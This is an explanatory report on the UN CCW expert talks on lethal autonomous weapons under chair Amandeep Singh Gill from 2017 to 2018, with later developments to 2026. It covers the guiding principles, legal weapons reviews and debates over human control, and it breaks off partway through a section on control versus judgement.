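# The CCW autonomous weapons talks under chair Amandeep Singh Gill, 2017 to 2018

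## How the talks were set up, and the chair's food-for-thought paper

The first formal United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons took place in Geneva in three one-week sessions between November 2017 and August 2018. Amandeep Singh Gill, then India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired them. Delegates met as a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group, or GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The Group could discuss the weapons and make recommendations, but it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. It worked by consensus, so it could adopt a report only if no state objected.

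### The convention and the weapons

*The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Davis and Verbruggen's chapter in the 2018 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the CCW as an umbrella treaty. States conclude separate protocols under it, each banning or restricting particular weapons. Its five protocols cover landmines and incendiary weapons, among other subjects, and 125 states had joined the convention by the end of 2017.

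Of the CCW's protocols, the one on blinding lasers matters most to the debate on autonomous weapons. The parties banned these lasers in 1995, before anyone had acquired or used them, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *States convene to discuss killer robots* (2017) points out. (The Campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons.) In December 2016 the parties welcomed the continued absence of any confirmed use, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Supporters of a new treaty take this as proof that the CCW can act ahead of a technology. Davis and Verbruggen write, however, that many discussions within the convention have become deadlocked, in part because states exploit the consensus rule.

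States have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (autonomous weapons, or LAWS). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a workable one, which its adviser Neil Davison set out in *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a collection that the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017) published for the November session. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A person launches or activates the weapon, and its sensors and software then do the targeting. Selecting and attacking targets are the weapon's "critical functions", as distinct from functions such as navigation. The definition covers some weapons already in service, including missile defences and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area in search of a target. Davison kept it broad to set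 the scope for discussion without deciding in advance which of these weapons are unlawful.

The law in question is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflict is fought. Three of its rules bear directly on autonomous weapons:

- Distinction: attackers must tell military objectives from civilian objects, and active combatants from civilians and from fighters who are out of action.
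- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack: they must call off or halt an attack once it is clear that its target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm would be excessive.

Davison argues that these rules bind people, who cannot transfer the duty to a machine. A weapon therefore raises a legal problem when it stops its commander from making the judgements the rules require. His example is a mobile weapon that searches a wide area for a long time with no supervision or communication. The commander who authorised the launch does not know exactly where or when the weapon will attack, and so may be unable to judge proportionality or react if civilians arrive.

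### A session lost to unpaid dues

CCW states had discussed autonomous weapons informally for three years before the Group existed. In 2013 they gave their chairperson a mandate to convene a meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A French chair ran the 2014 meeting, and a German chair ran those of 2015 and 2016. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that participants at the 2014 meeting agreed that existing law applied to all new weapons but disagreed about whether it already made autonomous weapons illegal.

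At the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, the parties moved the subject to a new formal body, the Group, which was open to all CCW states. They gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and named Gill as chair. They also adopted a list of subjects, which Davis and Verbruggen set out. The list began with the characteristics of autonomous weapons, a working definition and the application of international law. It continued with human rights law "when applicable", accountability, ethics, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, proliferation and cyber operations.

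The parties agreed that the Group would first meet from 24 to 28 April 2017 if the money was in place by 1 March, and otherwise from 21 to 25 August. It met on neither set of dates, because several states had not paid their assessed contributions and a new United Nations accounting system required all the money for a meeting in advance. Brazil owed about 70 percent of the debt, by the Campaign's figures, and had paid nothing since 2010, according to Wareham (2017), in *Report on Activities*. Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who presided over the CCW that year, postponed the April session and then cancelled it. Brazil paid about two months before the second session, due in November, which cut the deficit to $56,000. The session went ahead, giving Gill five days of talks instead of the planned ten.

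The cancellation drew outside attention. In August, artificial intelligence and robotics companies signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), welcoming the Group, commending Gill's appointment and offering technical advice. The Campaign called 2017 a "lost year". In December, Gill and three other CCW officeholders tried to make up time by moving the next session forward to February 2018, but in January Gill restored the original dates after checking room availability and finances. The Group met on 13–17 November 2017, 9–13 April 2018 and 27–31 August 2018.

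### Gill's questions and his reasons for them

Gill prepared for the November session with a three-page "food-for-thought" paper, dated 4 September 2017 and numbered CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.1. Michael Biontino, the German chair, had also used one in 2015. Such a paper suits a body that works by consensus, because the chair can put questions to delegations without first negotiating the wording with them.

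Gill's questions fell under technology, military effects, and law and ethics. Those on technology and on law and ethics extended beyond weapons to artificial intelligence in general. *The Implications of Emerging Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bode and Huelss 2017), a policy brief written in reply, addresses two of the military questions: whether autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for the use of force, and whether they could encourage asymmetric or covert uses of it. Bode and Huelss based their answer on the record of armed drones. States that used drones to kill terrorist suspects had stretched the legal tests for self-defence, for instance by treating every member of a terrorist group as an imminent threat. Bode and Huelss argued that autonomous weapons would probably be used in similar ways and would blur the law further.

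He gave his reasons in his introduction to the UNODA collection. He wrote that the Group should begin with a thorough review of the technology "writ large" and its military applications, because eighteen months is a long time in computing and the CCW had to catch up before it could hold a discussion based on facts. It should also keep examining law and ethics, including new rules for civilian machines such as self-driving cars. He also wanted a shared vocabulary, which meant working on terms such as "meaningful human control", the phrase that supporters of a treaty prefer, and "appropriate human judgement", which is close to the American phrase. Policy options would come in "the next stage".

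Gill also had a tactical reason to leave definitions for later. Davis and Verbruggen write that earlier talks had stalled over them, and that he steered the Group away from the subject to avoid another deadlock. His own country, India, similarly warned in the general debate against rushing to consensus on definitions or regulations while understanding of the technology was incomplete.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected before the session opened that the agenda was too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. It thought that several of Gill's questions had no direct bearing on autonomous weapons, and that a debate on artificial intelligence and society could take the Group outside its mandate. The agenda left out human rights. Many had hoped the Group would start on a working definition, but Gill had put that off until 2018. The Campaign also thought that after years of listening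 to invited specialists, governments should send their own experts to explain what they would and would not accept.

The Campaign had the better case on human rights. The subject was on the list that states had adopted in 2016, and Gill's introduction gives no reason for dropping it. The United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions had addressed each of the informal meetings but not this one. In a later assessment of the forum, SIPRI still reports criticism that its focus on IHL leaves human rights questions aside.

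The dispute over definitions is harder to settle. Israel thought it was too early to define autonomous weapons, while the United Kingdom thought it was too early to ban them without a definition. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, called this a catch-22. Work on a definition could have used up the five days, as Gill feared, but postponing it also postponed any treaty that depended on it. Teicher (2025), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, reports that some states saw the insistence on a definition as a kind of filibuster. Egypt offered a way round the problem by recalling that states had banned blinding lasers without first defining them.

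### The session of November 2017

Eighty-six states took part. The most detailed accounts of the week come from supporters of a ban. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign, and Ray Acheson reported for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation that belongs to the Campaign. They fully recorded who spoke, but what they chose to emphasise should be read with some care.

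Gill gave each of his three headings a panel of invited experts and added a fourth panel on cross-cutting questions. On the first afternoon he tried to keep the discussion on artificial intelligence in general, but the participants kept returning to weapons (Acheson 2017, *Confronting reality*). Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex told them that there would be no ethical robots even in fifty years, so responsibility would always lie with a person or a human institution. Gary Marcus of New York University said that the systems of the day could not cope with anomalous situations. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that nobody could doubt that autonomous weapons were feasible, only that they could comply with the law. He wanted states to treat them as weapons of mass destruction because they would be cheap, indiscriminate and easy to spread.

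The speaker campaigners noticed most was Sean Legassick of DeepMind, the artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent. Wareham writes that he affirmed the company's "institutional support for a ban". In Acheson's more cautious report of the same talk, Legassick argues from the general principle that human control should be stricter where the potential for harm is greater, and concludes that no weapon system should be deployed without human control. That comes close to endorsing a ban, but a government could accept the conclusion and still prefer to secure it by other means.

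When Russia said that the deployment of autonomous weapons was far off, the panellists disagreed, replying that a weapon that could comply with the law was far off but that someone could already build a crude one that attacked a single category of person. This was the kind of factual question that Gill hoped experts could clear up. Two days later Russia told the Group again that autonomous weapons would not be deployed "any time soon". Scharre (2017), in *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, named another difficulty with starting from the facts, which was that the technology was constantly changing and had advanced since the last meeting eighteen months before.

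Acheson (2017), in *Losing control*, noted that Tuesday's speakers on military effects were more enthusiastic about autonomous weapons than those on technology or law. Egypt and Sierra Leone challenged one panellist's claim that the weapons would reduce civilian casualties, and Uganda and Pakistan raised proliferation and the risk of an arms race. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to confining the talks to future technologies. On the legal and ethical panel, Marie-Hélène Parizeau presented the findings of a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science, which held that delegating to a machine the moral responsibility for taking a life violates human dignity.

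On Wednesday afternoon Gill invited comments on his paper, and sixteen delegations spoke. According to Acheson's report, most of them passed over the paper's questions and argued about remedies, from a ban to a political declaration, and about the definition Gill had postponed. France, Germany and Russia wanted the definition to cover only future systems, while Brazil would not exclude existing technology. Russia also rejected the ICRC's focus on critical functions, arguing that machines were already better than people at targeting and that it was not sure it wanted to return the task to people.

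On human control, the Netherlands argued that a ban on autonomous weapons was unnecessary as long as people kept meaningful control in the "wider loop", which covers more than the moment of attack. Brazil answered that the wider loop helps establish who is responsible afterwards, but that only control in the "inner loop" can show whether a weapon is compatible with IHL. The United States said that no single level of control could suit every weapon. Switzerland saw a gap in national weapons reviews, because a new weapon may draw on a network of older systems that no one has ever reviewed as weapons. On pace, Russia asked for "little steps", while China warned against building the fence after the sheep had been eaten.

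### What the Group agreed and what the chair wrote

Gill presented a draft report on Thursday and an amended one on Friday. Most states complained that it lacked ambition and urgency. Gill replied that he shared the disappointment from a national perspective, but that it could sharpen the next year's discussion, when the Group could take up policy directions. The Group adopted the report by consensus at about seven that evening.

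Its conclusions included a statement that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. The passage that states negotiated hardest, according to Wareham, set three areas of work for 2018:

- the characterization of the weapons, meaning a description that would promote a common understanding of them without committing anyone to a legal definition;
- human-machine interaction in the development, deployment and use of the technology;
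- possible options for addressing the humanitarian and security challenges, "without prejudging policy outcomes".

The first two closely matched the shared vocabulary Gill had asked for. The third brought in policy, as his critics wanted, without obliging any state to accept a particular result.

Gill attached a summary of the discussions to the report. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) lists it as an annex, separate from the conclusions and recommendations. No state present blocked the conclusions, so a delegation can hold the others to them in later talks. The summary is Gill's account of what he heard, and no state had to approve its wording. He could therefore explain, for example, more frankly than a negotiated text might have allowed, that proposals for a working definition had failed because states disagreed about whether it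 should include weapons already deployed, defensive systems or semi-autonomous ones.

The parties kept to this distinction when they met the following week. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that meeting records that they "noted" the report as a whole and "welcomed" only its conclusions and recommendations. They then gave the Group ten more days in 2018, with Gill again in the chair. In 2016 they had likewise described the reports from the informal meetings as submitted by the chairpersons "under their own responsibility". The Group's 2018 report also separates agreed text from the chair's, with agreed chapters in the body and Gill's summary in Annex III. Later chairs have continued the practice. In 2025 the chair submitted a background paper on human judgement and control and a separate summary of the year's first session, both of which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents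 from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

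## The agreement that international humanitarian law applies

At the end of the November 2017 session, the Group concluded that international humanitarian law covers every weapons system in full, and that this extends to autonomous weapons that states might develop and use. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, it also concluded that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict, and that its own work should not hamper civilian research. In August 2018 the Group developed these points into ten Possible Guiding Principles, which appear in the agreed chapters of its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

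### The ten principles

The Group affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". In the order of the report, they are:

- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous weapons.
- (b) People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This holds across a weapon's whole life cycle.
- (c) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a "responsible chain of human command and control".
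- (d) States must determine, in accordance with their legal obligations, whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.
- (e) States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorist groups obtain them.
- (f) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
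- (g) States should consider using the technology to help in "upholding compliance" with the law.
- (h) States should not treat the technology as if it were human when they draft policy.
- (i) The talks and any resulting policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (j) The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the subject, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

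In 2017 the Group had spoken of the responsibility of states. Principle (b) adds the responsibility of the people who make the decisions. Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur explained why to the Group in April 2018, saying that nobody can hold a machine accountable or penalise it.

Principle (h) follows from the same idea. In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written for the British organisation Article 36, Richard Moyes points out that the proportionality rule binds people. Opponents of autonomous weapons often object that a machine cannot apply the rule, but this implicitly hands people's duty to the machine. The sounder objection is that a commander who uses the weapon may be unable to apply the rule, which keeps attention on the person who decided to launch it.

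### What the law demands of a commander

Moyes thinks principle (a) adds nothing, since no state had argued that IHL did not apply. That is a little harsh, because the principle makes it harder for a government to claim later that a new technology falls outside existing law. But the principle does not identify which weapons are unlawful, and it leaves out human rights law, which matters when police or security forces use a weapon outside armed conflict.

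Davison's example of a weapon that searches a wide area unsupervised for a long time shows how much work remains after everyone agrees that the law applies. A commander who uses it has to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions without knowing where or when it will strike.

Nobody will look at the target before the strike, so respecting distinction means judging in advance whether the weapon's sensors and software will pick out lawful targets in every situation it may meet. This is easier for a tank, which is a military objective by its nature, than for a civilian bus, which is one only while it serves a military purpose. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers but returned to civilian use before the strike. Human targets are harder still, because the law protects soldiers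 who are wounded or surrendering.

The commander Davison describes lacks the information about likely civilian harm and military advantage needed to judge proportionality. The weapon might find a tank in an empty field or beside an occupied apartment block, and a strike could be lawful in the first case and unlawful in the second. The commander could confine the weapon to an area known to hold no civilians, but that knowledge goes out of date if the weapon operates over a wide area for a long time.

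The rule on precautions may require a commander to cancel an attack if circumstances change after launch, but a commander without a communication link will not learn of the change and could not cancel the attack. Davison argues in the UNODA collection that where testing and limits set in advance cannot ensure compliance, people must keep the ability to supervise the weapon and cancel an attack.

A weapon without a recall function can still be lawful. In 2018 delegates heard about an anti-tank artillery system whose crew choose only the target area. Each of its two munitions scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, and the warhead destroys itself if it finds no target. Nobody can abort the attack after the munitions separate, yet the system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. Somewhere between this system and Davison's weapon,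 the area becomes too large or the search too long, but IHL sets no numerical limit for either.

Principle (b) stops anyone from blaming the machine for a violation, but it does not guarantee that a court will find a person guilty. A state is responsible for violations that its armed forces commit with an autonomous weapon. Convicting an individual is harder. Davison notes that a programmer may know nothing of the situation in which the weapon is used, and that a commander may not know the time and place of the attack, so either may lack the knowledge or intent that criminal liability requires. A commander who recklessly activates a weapon with unpredictable effects could still be liable.

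### Whether existing law is enough

The Group's 2018 report contains two positions consistent with the agreement. Some delegations argued that no further legal measures were needed because IHL already applied in full, while others replied that it applied but was insufficient. Before the first session, the United States had stated in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) that the law of war was a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, list Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that opposed further legal measures in 2019.

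The case for relying on existing law is stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. The rules apply to any technology, so they already forbid a commander to launch Davison's weapon where its use would breach them. Davison concluded that IHL limits how autonomous a weapon may lawfully be. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) argues that a new prohibition might also ban weapons that spare civilians.

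That paper describes five ways in which autonomy could reduce civilian harm. Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves when they are no longer needed. Artificial intelligence can search hours of surveillance video for signs of civilians, and planning software can estimate the likely damage from a strike in minutes rather than hours or days. Automated targeting can make weapons more accurate. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties over seven years against the Thanh Hoa bridge before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Finally, robots can scout ahead of troops, who then have less need to return fire in a hurry. The United States concluded that governments should encourage such innovation and not "stigmatize or ban" it.

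These examples make a good case for precision and better information, but most of them do not involve a machine choosing what to attack. The crews at Thanh Hoa knew which bridge they meant to hit, and video analysis gives a commander information but does not fire weapons. The closest example is the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find and strike armoured vehicles, but the United States gave no casualty figures for it. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists separately the use of autonomous functions to select and engage targets that the commander did not know of at activation, which is the kind of use the dispute is mostly about.

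In August 2018, Noel Sharkey criticized the optimism about compliance with IHL. He was speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that wants a ban. ICRAC (2018) said that nobody could guarantee compliance and that there was "absolutely no evidence" that future technology would achieve it. Sharkey called relying on such technology "hopeware". He pointed to bias in decision algorithms and face recognition, and warned that states would find it hard to turn back after investing heavily.

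Artificial intelligence has advanced a great deal since then, so Sharkey's examples carry less weight than they did. His point about the burden of proof still stands. A commander needs to know how a particular weapon will behave in a particular place, perhaps against an enemy trying to deceive it, and a good average score in testing does not settle that. (By speaking of technology that complies with the law, Sharkey also made the slip that principle (h) warns against. But the argument survives translation: nobody had shown that commanders could rely on these weapons and still meet their own duties.)

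A government that trusts existing law can correctly answer that the law already forbids commanders to use a weapon they cannot rely on, but this leaves each state to decide which of its own weapons are too unreliable to use. Davison called for internationally agreed limits to ensure compliance with IHL and to satisfy ethical considerations. Such limits would give states a common standard. Some critics also want rules that IHL does not contain. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Austria, Brazil and Mexico wanted moral considerations to help determine the human role, and that these states believed ethics require direct human agency in decisions to use force. Better compliance with existing rules would not satisfy that demand. Even for compliance alone, whether existing law is enough depends heavily on how well states check their own weapons.

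### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to conduct a legal review to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon.

Article 36 binds only the protocol's parties, and several important military powers, including the United States and India, have not joined. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked a principle that declared the reviews compulsory for everyone. Principle (d) avoids the problem with its opening words, "In accordance with States' obligations under international law". A party to the protocol can read them as a reference to Article 36, while a state outside it accepts no new duty. The advocacy group Article 36 similarly interprets the phrase as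 avoiding any implication that the full obligation is customary law, which can bind states without a treaty. Although it is outside the protocol, the United States (2019) called reviews essential to implementing IHL.

Autonomy makes a review more demanding. The person who fires an ordinary weapon can judge the target shortly before the attack, but a commander using an autonomous one makes that judgement earlier and relies on the weapon to behave as expected afterwards. Davison therefore wants reviewers to require very high confidence in the weapon's predictability and reliability. Predictability is knowledge of how the weapon will function in given circumstances and with what effects, and reliability is knowledge of how consistently it will function as intended.

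Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, listed four difficulties for the Group in August 2018:

- When to review. A state must decide which changes to an existing weapon call for a new review. Delegates had already asked in April whether a self-learning system would need one every time it changed itself.
- What to test against. Reviewers have to consider IHL, other treaties, the operating environment and ethics. They must also consider the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and public conscience where no treaty covers the case.
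- How to conduct the review. States have wide discretion over the process, and must find enough people with the right expertise.
- How to deal with uncertainty. Unpredictable behaviour raises new questions of compliance and makes testing difficult.

In the discussion that followed, delegates noted that states publish few of their reviews, which makes their quality hard to assess. Some feared that outside verification would interfere in national affairs. According to Gill's summary, delegates agreed that sharing national practice would be valuable. Austria objected in 2019 that national reviews, conducted at each state's discretion, do not contribute to international standards. The shortage of published reviews weakens the case for relying on existing law alone, since governments that make this case are asking others to trust reviews they usually cannot read.

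### The principles from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the Group added an eleventh principle and recommended dropping the word "possible". Under the new principle, listed as (c), human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with international law, and its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The CCW parties adopted the eleven principles that November, keeping the reservation about future discussions.

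Through the Alliance for Multilateralism, France and Germany then presented the text of the principles as a political declaration, a joint statement that is not legally binding. Moyes complained that this let them claim they had delivered the declaration they had promised without adding anything to the text. He pointed out that the principles' introduction describes them as guidance for further work. He valued the new principle only as "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere", and worried that repeating uncontested points could become a comfortable habit that kept states from discussing harder questions.

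By December 2025 the Group had provisionally agreed on much more detailed wording, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The text keeps the statements that IHL applies fully and that accountability cannot pass to machines. It adds that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". In its statement *Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the passage on accountability.

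The more important change is a prohibition on using autonomous weapons when their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This addresses Davison's example far more directly than principle (a). Under the December text, states should also restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, though it still sets no figures. It calls for reviews of modifications that significantly affect targeting, which answers part of Dörmann's question about when to review. It has no counterpart to the principles on terrorist acquisition, peaceful uses and the technology's possible help with compliance.

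Reviews remained in dispute. Under the December text, states "should" conduct them "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the Group in March to delete the second phrase so that the requirements could become the basis for legal rules.

In August 2026 the ICRC supported the July draft of the Group's final report as a basis for negotiations, but warned against a text that merely restated IHL. It wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to restore a provision limiting the weapons to objectives that are military by nature. The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

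The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the report the following week at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He told delegates that it affirmed that IHL applies and contained related prohibitions and measures on accountability. The Group recommended that states endorse these elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same reservation it had attached to the principles in 2018.

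States still drew opposite conclusions from the agreement. Russia told the meeting that IHL applied fully and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions, and wanted legal clarity in place of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". In another United Nations transcript from September, Türkiye said it understood the report's references to control and human judgement to create no legal standards beyond existing IHL.

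## The work on human-machine interaction

In April 2018 the Group made human control the focus of its work, after delegates had failed to agree on what an autonomous weapon was. Disputes over the meaning of "autonomy" had taken up most of the November 2017 session, according to *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a paper from the Danish Institute for International Studies. The Group still had no definition by the end of August 2018, but it had agreed on a chapter about what people do at each stage of a weapon's life.

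### Four ways to characterize the weapon

In April, delegates worked from four approaches to characterization. The 2018 report of the GGE on LAWS sets them out in Annex III, Gill's summary:

- Separative: set aside characteristics that have no bearing on the purposes of the CCW, and collect those that definitely do.
- Cumulative: put every proposed characteristic on a master list, from physical performance to reliability, then test each against technical, legal-humanitarian or political-security criteria.
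- Accountability: ask which functions and decisions people hand to the machine, and in what setting, so that states and people can still answer for the result. This approach avoids levels of autonomy altogether.
- Purpose and effect: start from the consequences that states want or fear. Some delegations added that policy should drive definitions, not the other way around.

The agreed chapter on characterization comes closest to the accountability approach. The Group noted there that a focus on the human element was "necessary in addressing accountability and responsibility", and that technical characteristics alone might not be enough.

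It had practical doubts about technical criteria. Technology moves quickly, so a threshold based on endurance or sophisticated targeting could soon go out of date. Autonomy is also a matter of degree and can vary between functions of the same weapon. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself may leave every decision to fire to its operator, while a simple stationary gun may choose its own targets. A ranking by overall autonomy would put the drone above the gun, although the gun raises the harder legal question. According to Reaching Critical Will, Sweden had warned in November 2017 that a technical definition was problematic for technology with both civilian and military uses.

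Gill's summary also lists nine descriptions of an autonomous weapon that delegations had suggested by August, up from five in April. The descriptions differed on whether they covered the anti-tank artillery shell that delegates heard about in August, whose munitions find their own targets. The shell fits "a system that can select and attack targets without human intervention". Another description covers only unmanned systems "other than ammunition", which excludes the shell. A third requires the system to understand "higher level intent and direction", which no shell could do. The British Ministry of Defence had used that wording, according to Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018), which welcomed signs that the ministry was becoming more flexible.

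Many governments preferred to describe autonomous weapons by the human control over them, so the debates on characterization and on the human role overlapped. Surber's (2018) *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts* records a proposal to merge the two in the August report. The Group rejected the proposal.

### The sunrise slide

Gill gave delegates three slides in April as a reference for the debate on the human role. One divided a weapon's life into stages, or "touch points", at which people can exert control. Delegates called it the "sunrise" slide. It had four stages in April and six in the agreed chapter of the August report:

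- (0) Political direction before development. Governments decide which weapons they want and what policies developers must follow.
- (1) Research and development. Programmers write the algorithms, specialists train the software and engineers join it to the hardware. They also decide whether the operator will have any means of intervening.
- (2) Testing, evaluation and certification. Testers judge whether the weapon behaves as intended in its likely uses, and officials can refuse to approve it.
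- (3) Deployment, training, command and control. Commanders set the mission and decide when and where to use force. Trainers make sure that operators know what the weapon can and cannot do.
- (4) Use and abort. An operator activates the weapon, monitors it and, if the design allows, overrides it or cancels the attack.
- (5) Assessment after use. Investigators establish what happened and who must answer for it, which may require the weapon to keep records.

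In April some delegations suggested adding stages before and after Gill's original four. According to *Human control for human rights* (Acheson 2018), the British paper for August added "national policies" at the start and "battle damage assessment / lessons learned" at the end. The Group also added training to stage 3.

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), written after the April session, only suggests that accountability could run through the stages. In August the Group agreed that it does, and that people must remain accountable at all times for decisions on the use of force.

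A solid line on the slide indicated that national rules could cover every stage, while international or industry regulation might cover only some. A government could therefore accept the whole diagram without agreeing that other states had any say over its laboratories or test ranges.

### Four weapons and the diagram

In August, Sweden discussed the anti-tank shell in a presentation titled "Sensor-fuzed munition: An autonomous weapon?". The shell is a good test of the diagram because nobody can call back its two munitions after release.

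Before development, a government has to decide whether it wants a shell that cannot be recalled after firing. Engineers then choose the heat and radar readings that will count as a tank. They also set the area that each munition scans, a circle 200 metres across, and make the munition destroy itself if it finds no target. Testers can measure how often the sensors mistake a lorry for a tank, and legal reviewers can assess that error rate. During training and deployment, crews learn the weapon's limits and commanders decide where to use it. At stage 4, the crew choose the target area and fire, which is the last human decision because they cannot abort the attack. Afterwards, investigators can compare what the munitions hit with what the crew expected.

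On this description, using the shell involves a good deal of human direction. Nobody can correct a mistake after release, so the sensor settings and the choice of area have to be right beforehand. The presenter argued that the shell's precision also gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead.

The staged view also helps diagnose failures, because a failure in use may have its cause or remedy at another stage. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) gives the example of Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft. Studies of such accidents found that operators were often at fault and that better training could prevent the mistakes.

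But the diagram can make very different weapons look alike. Davison's weapon, which searches a wide area for a long time without supervision, would go through the same six stages as the shell. A government would approve it, engineers would build and test it, and a commander would launch it. The two weapons differ in the size of the area and the length of the search, which the diagram doesn't show.

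The defence system against rockets, artillery and mortars, an example from the April session, differs from the shell at stage 4. It needs a high level of automation to react in time, but an operator watches it and can intervene. The operator has more control over the individual shot than the shell's crew have, but does not necessarily give it more thought. The operator may have only seconds, while the crew may have had much longer to consider who is inside the circle.

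How much a stop button matters also depends on what the weapon attacks. The iPRAW panel, an international group of researchers, compared a system that intercepts incoming munitions with one that also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision could provide meaningful control over the interception. The counterattack would require someone to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement about it.

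The other two examples were naval. One was an underwater vessel in development that would compare sonar readings with an onboard ship registry and withhold or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian ship. Gill wrote in April that the vessel "would" lead to greater compliance with IHL, and in August that it "could". "Could" is better because the result depends heavily on the people who compile the registry and test the sonar.

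The other system clears naval mines. Underwater vehicles find and identify a mine, then a surface vessel launches a neutralizer that confirms the target and disables it. An operator on a mothership can abort the mission. The stated aim of the United States' *Autonomy in Mine Countermeasures* (2018) was to show how autonomy can save time and protect people from indiscriminate threats.

The four weapons target munitions, ships, armoured vehicles and mines. The Group had no worked example of a weapon that targets people, the case in which the law is hardest to apply.

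### What the experts thought people were for

Gill asked the April panel whether a complete loss of human control could ever be acceptable or even desirable. Mary Cummings of Duke University, a former US Navy fighter pilot, divided the release of a weapon between a decider, an executor and a validator. With a drone, a person decides, the machine executes and a person validates. With an autonomous weapon, a computer would be the validator. She thought such weapons could discriminate far better than people, whose reactions lag, but only if engineers solved the existing problems with computer perception. She also doubted that anyone knew how to certify them.

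Viacheslav Pshikhopov, who directed a Russian robotics institute, made a blunter case for the machine. He attributed ten percent of all losses of unmanned systems to human error, and asked whether it was better to let an operator take the wrong decision and let people die. In August, by contrast, Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services argued that human judgement remained important because deep learning systems that were otherwise highly accurate could make glaring mistakes with great confidence.

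On the same August panel, Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy argued that autonomous weapons would help armed forces cope with uncertainty by deciding faster and more accurately than people. Knut Dörmann of the ICRC replied that a weapon able to start an attack by itself creates uncertainty about the attack's place, timing and nature.

Korpela and Dörmann could both be right, since a machine may interpret a scene better than a soldier does and still leave its commander without knowing what it is about to hit. Better sensors and software since 2018 have strengthened Korpela's point, but Dörmann's still applies. Anthony Gillespie of University College London came nearest to a practical question when he asked at what point in the chain of decisions human involvement could acceptably end.

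### Control or judgement

Another of Gill's slides collected the terms that delegations used for the human role. He arranged them so that delegates could combine one from each column:

| Verb | Qualifier | Human ... |
|---|---|---|
| ensuring, exerting, maintaining, preserving | appropriate, meaningful, substantive, sufficient, minimum level of, minimum indispensable extent of | control, decision, involvement, judgment, participation, responsibility, supervision, validation |

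The columns yield 192 phrases. Most of the argument concerned two of them, "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The United States argued in a paper that control differs from judgement. An operator with full control of a weapon who approves every recommended strike by reflex exercises little judgement. Taking control away from a person can also serve that person's intentions, as when a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. The United States added that control is only one means of complying with IHL.

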